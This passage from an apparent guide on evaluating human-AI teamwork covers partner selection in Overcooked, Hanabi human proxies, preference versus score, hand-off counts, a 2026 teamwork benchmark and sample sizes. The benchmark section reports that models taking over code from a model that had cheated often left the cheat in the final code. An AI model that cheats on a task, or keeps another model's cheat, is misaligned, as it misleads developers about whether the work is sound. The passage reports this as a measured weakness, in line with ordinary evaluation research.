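Agents from other training runs are easy to obtain to use as test partners, but they often behave much like the partners an agent trained with. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a more deliberate way to choose them for the cooking game *Overcooked*.

They first create partners with particular habits by giving each one the normal reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a plate. Each partner trains with a second agent, called its "best response", which earns only the normal reward and therefore learns to work well with that partner.

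The next step is to select partners who require teammates to respond in ways that differ as much as possible. Two partners can behave differently and still need the same thing from a teammate. For example, a polite developer and a curt one may both want to see a plan before any edits, while a third wants a quick fix without questions. A test with only the first two would cover less variety than it appears to.

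To compare two best responses, the program counts how often each event happens in their games and calculates how similar the counts are. For a similarity *s* between 0 and 1, their diversity is 1 − *s*², so a similarity of 0.9 gives a diversity of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. For larger groups, the program calculates the determinant of the table of all the similarities, which is close to zero when some responses nearly duplicate others. The final set also includes earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.

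The score is the agent's result with a partner divided by the result that the best response to that partner would get. Suppose the agent earns 60 of a possible 80 points with a weak partner and 120 of a possible 240 with a strong one. Its score is 0.75 with the weak partner and 0.5 with the strong one, so it coordinated better with the weak partner, although it earned half as many points.

To check the method, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five kinds of agent by their results with people and with each of three sets of test partners. A value of 1 means the ranking with test partners was identical to the ranking with people.

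| Test partners | Coordination Ring kitchen | Counter Circuit kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This evidence is encouraging but limited, since swapping two neighbouring agents in a ranking of five lowers the rank correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. The agents also fell further short of the best response with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones, so a tester who uses only moderately skilled partners may overrate an agent.

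Somebody still has to list the events by hand, and the researchers acknowledge that no list is likely to cover every partner. For example, it is easy to include a preference for reviewing plans, but harder to represent a developer who changes the goal partway through the day.

### What human proxies miss

A human proxy costs less than a group of volunteers and can play thousands of games. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* uses unusually good proxies for *Hanabi*. The researchers trained models to imitate human play, using data from more than 100,000 two-player games. Models trained only this way often failed in unfamiliar situations, and lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games with copies of themselves. The researchers then trained them further with reinforcement learning, penalising them for departing too far from human play, and the failure rate fell to 0.1% or less.

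The finished two-player proxies chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time and gave hints about as often as people did. The researchers keep the proxies on their own server to discourage developers from tuning their agents to them. Each developer has to register a test in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games.

Even these proxies represent only part of what a person would do. They learned from a single online community with its own conventions. They respond to events within a game but don't learn from one game to the next. They also can't become frustrated, stop trying or explain what confused them. The researchers say the ultimate check would be to have people play with the proxies, and they leave that test for future work.

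Results also depend on which proxy the tester chooses. Level 4 off-belief agents averaged 21.04 points with these proxies but 16.76 with the older proxy that Hu and colleagues used.

Testing with a human proxy can even rank agents in the wrong order. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents in the Counter Circuit kitchen, pairing each with a copy of itself, with a human proxy and with people. Two of the agents, Fictitious Co-Play and COLE (Li, Zhang and colleagues' method for incompatible partners), were described earlier. The other two were MEP, which rewards variety among the training partners, and HSP, which gives those partners hidden preferences.

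| Agent | With its own copy | With a human proxy | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 100 | 76 |
| MEP | 100 | 140 | 50 |
| HSP | 120 | 160 | 41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 60 | 100 | 23 |

HSP ranked first with the proxy but third with people, while COLE rose from joint last to first. The final study had only 31 people, so the ranking with people is uncertain. Even so, a team should use a proxy mainly to rule out very poor agents, then choose among the rest by testing them with people.

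### When people prefer an agent that scores no better

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, expected people to score higher with a learned agent than with a rule-based one, and to like it more. They had 29 people play three games with a learned Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Participants didn't know which agent was which. The researchers varied the order, which mattered because scores were significantly higher in the second set of games, whichever agent came second.

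The type of agent made no significant difference to the score (p = 0.709). But when participants compared the agents directly, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which they preferred, trusted and understood more. They were split on the eighth, which was about mental workload.

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the agents were equally good, and individual results varied greatly. One participant scored 70 out of 75 over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Two others who scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the Other-Play agent expressed the same preference.

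The 19 more experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. A team should therefore recruit testers who know the work but are new to the agent. Students might not notice agent habits that would irritate an experienced payments developer.

In the larger 2025 study, the correlation between the team's score and people's ratings of its teamwork was only 0.20 when an agent that played at random was left out, so scores explained about 4% of the variation in ratings. How well an agent played with a mixed pool of other AI agents didn't predict people's ratings either, although that comparison included only seven agents. Some off-belief agents received the highest ratings, so people evidently don't object to learned agents in general.

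Obvious mistakes seem to be part of the explanation. Participants in the 2025 study could press a button to flag their partner's last move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the hints had already shown that the card was unplayable. A similar button in a coding agent would let the payments team record what confuses new users with little effort.

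A test can't rely on preference alone, because people may like an agent that agrees with their mistakes. But preference still matters when operators can choose whether to use the agent. Some participants in the 2021 study stopped trying to cooperate with the Other-Play agent after it ignored their hints. A developer who gives up on an agent in the same way will stop mentioning things like the finance report to it.

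### Whether a high score reflects teamwork

A capable person can also produce a good team score by working around a poor agent. To detect this, Biswas, Palod and colleagues counted how often one cook's action enabled a later action by the other, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They counted such a hand-off as constructive only if the onion ended up in a served soup and the cooks hadn't merely passed it back and forth.

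In a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, the number of constructive hand-offs between people and agents correlated strongly with the score (*r* = 0.81). The correlation was weak (*r* = 0.19) in Counter Circuit, where either cook could do the whole job. Teams with COLE averaged 76 points in Counter Circuit but fewer than two constructive hand-offs.

People did try to cooperate in Counter Circuit. They started 52% to 67% of the hand-offs, depending on the agent, but the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of those attempts. In the kitchen that required cooperation, the agents failed to take up about 40%. The researchers also paired the agents with a simple program that kept putting onions on the counter for them. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play never used any of these onions productively and scored zero.

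Few hand-offs can also mean that the pair is working efficiently. If a developer assigns a clearly described fault and gets back a correct fix, the two have little else to exchange. Ignored help is a better warning sign than few hand-offs. In a test of the payments migration, the developer could add the finance report to the plan halfway through and check whether the agent takes it into account in its later work.

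### Adding a teammate who causes a problem

Most of these tests use a partner who is at least trying to cooperate. The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, introduced in November 2026, adds one who gets in the way. It has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information, handling conflict and taking over someone else's work. A model attempts each task in three versions:

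1. Alone, with all the information it needs.
2. In a team where everyone behaves well.
3. In a team where one member causes a problem, such as pressing for an unsafe shortcut or keeping back an important fact.

The score for the third version includes only tasks the model solved alone, so a failure reflects its teamwork rather than a lack of ability. All 18 models scored lower when a teammate caused a problem than when the team behaved well. The drop ranged from 20.2 percentage points for Gemini 4 Argon to 46.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

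The five leading models passed at least 93% of the tests of unsafe pressure and misconduct. But when a teammate pushed for a worse deal and threatened to leave, the models reached the best deal for the team in only 14% of tests. They also failed 56 of the 165 tests in which they took over a coding task from a model that had cheated, and in 44 of those failures the cheat remained in the final code. A developer who switches models partway through a job therefore can't rely on the new model to fix what the old one did wrong.

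The benchmark doesn't measure how well agents work with operators. The difficult teammate chooses among scripted lines according to how AI judges classify the model's messages, and the other teammates are language models. An operator's role also differs from a teammate's. A model loses points if it gives in to a pushy colleague in a negotiation, but an operator who rejects an agent's proposal may simply be using their authority.

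The three versions are still useful for testing an agent with people. The payments team could have the agent fix a fault alone, then with a cooperative developer, then with a colleague who gives a vague answer or asks it to skip a failing test. If the agent did much worse in the third version than in the second, that would reveal a weakness that would not show up in a smooth demonstration.

### What to measure

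No single measure covers everything that matters about a pairing, so the team should choose several before the test begins.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Tasks that meet the agreed end state | The person may have rescued the agent's work |
| Time | The person's working time and the total time, separately | Fast work may need a long review later |
| Rework | Changes that somebody has to undo or redo within, say, two weeks | Some faults take longer to appear |
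| Interventions | Corrections, stops and takeovers | SWE-chat found many corrections in sessions that went well |
| Missed errors | Faulty work that the person approved | The team can count only the faults it planted or later found |
| Workload | Answers to a short questionnaire straight after the session | A low rating may mean the person gave up |
| Justified trust | How often the person accepts correct work and incorrect work | One overall acceptance rate hides the difference |

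Suppose one developer accepts 95% of the agent's correct fixes and 90% of its incorrect ones, and another accepts 90% of the correct fixes and 20% of the incorrect ones. The first trusts the agent more, but the second's trust is much better justified. Asking people how much they trust the agent wouldn't reveal whose trust is better justified.

Several researchers combine scores with ratings. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a study of 119 people that measured team score, workload, trust and how smoothly the work went. The researchers also limited how often the agents could act, to match an average person's speed, because a fast agent could otherwise raise the score without coordinating any better. Teams that don't want to write their own questions can use the two questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI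 Teamwork* (2026), which cover how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. The questionnaires were developed with data from 409 people in three studies.

### Comparing the pair with each side alone

Suppose the payments developer correctly fixes 70 of the 100 old faults alone, the agent fixes 80 alone, and the two together fix 76. The developer fixes 6 more faults with the agent's help, but the pair fixes 4 fewer than the agent alone because the developer sometimes replaces correct fixes with wrong ones. The team needs all three numbers because it would miss one of these effects if it compared the pair with only the developer or only the agent.

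In Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light experiment, people who used the AI without lessons were slightly less accurate than either people alone or the AI alone.

The pair may still be the better choice if it avoids the worst mistakes. If three of the agent's 20 errors would charge customers twice and none of the pair's 24 would, the team might reasonably accept the pair's lower success rate. This is another reason to record missed errors separately from success.

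### How many people a test needs

Suppose ten developers try a task with the agent and seven succeed, while ten others try it alone and four succeed. The difference is 30 percentage points, which would matter a great deal if it were real. The usual approximate formula for its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) = 0.21, or 21 points.

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from −12 to 72 points. The agent might more than double the success rate, or it might make developers slightly worse. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 17 to 43 points. An interval of 15 points either side would take about 77 people in each group.

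Ten tasks from each of the ten developers provide less information than one task from each of 100 developers, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. The team can get more from a small group by having everyone do one task alone and a similar one with the agent, which removes many of the differences between people from the comparison. Half should start alone and half with the agent, so that improvement with practice doesn't favor either condition. Each person can still provide only one first session with the same agent.

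Most teams can't recruit 77 developers, but a small test is still a good way to find problems. If one new user in three would take "ready" to mean the work is finished, the chance that at least one of five testers makes this mistake is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. The team can then change the message without knowing exactly how common the misunderstanding is.
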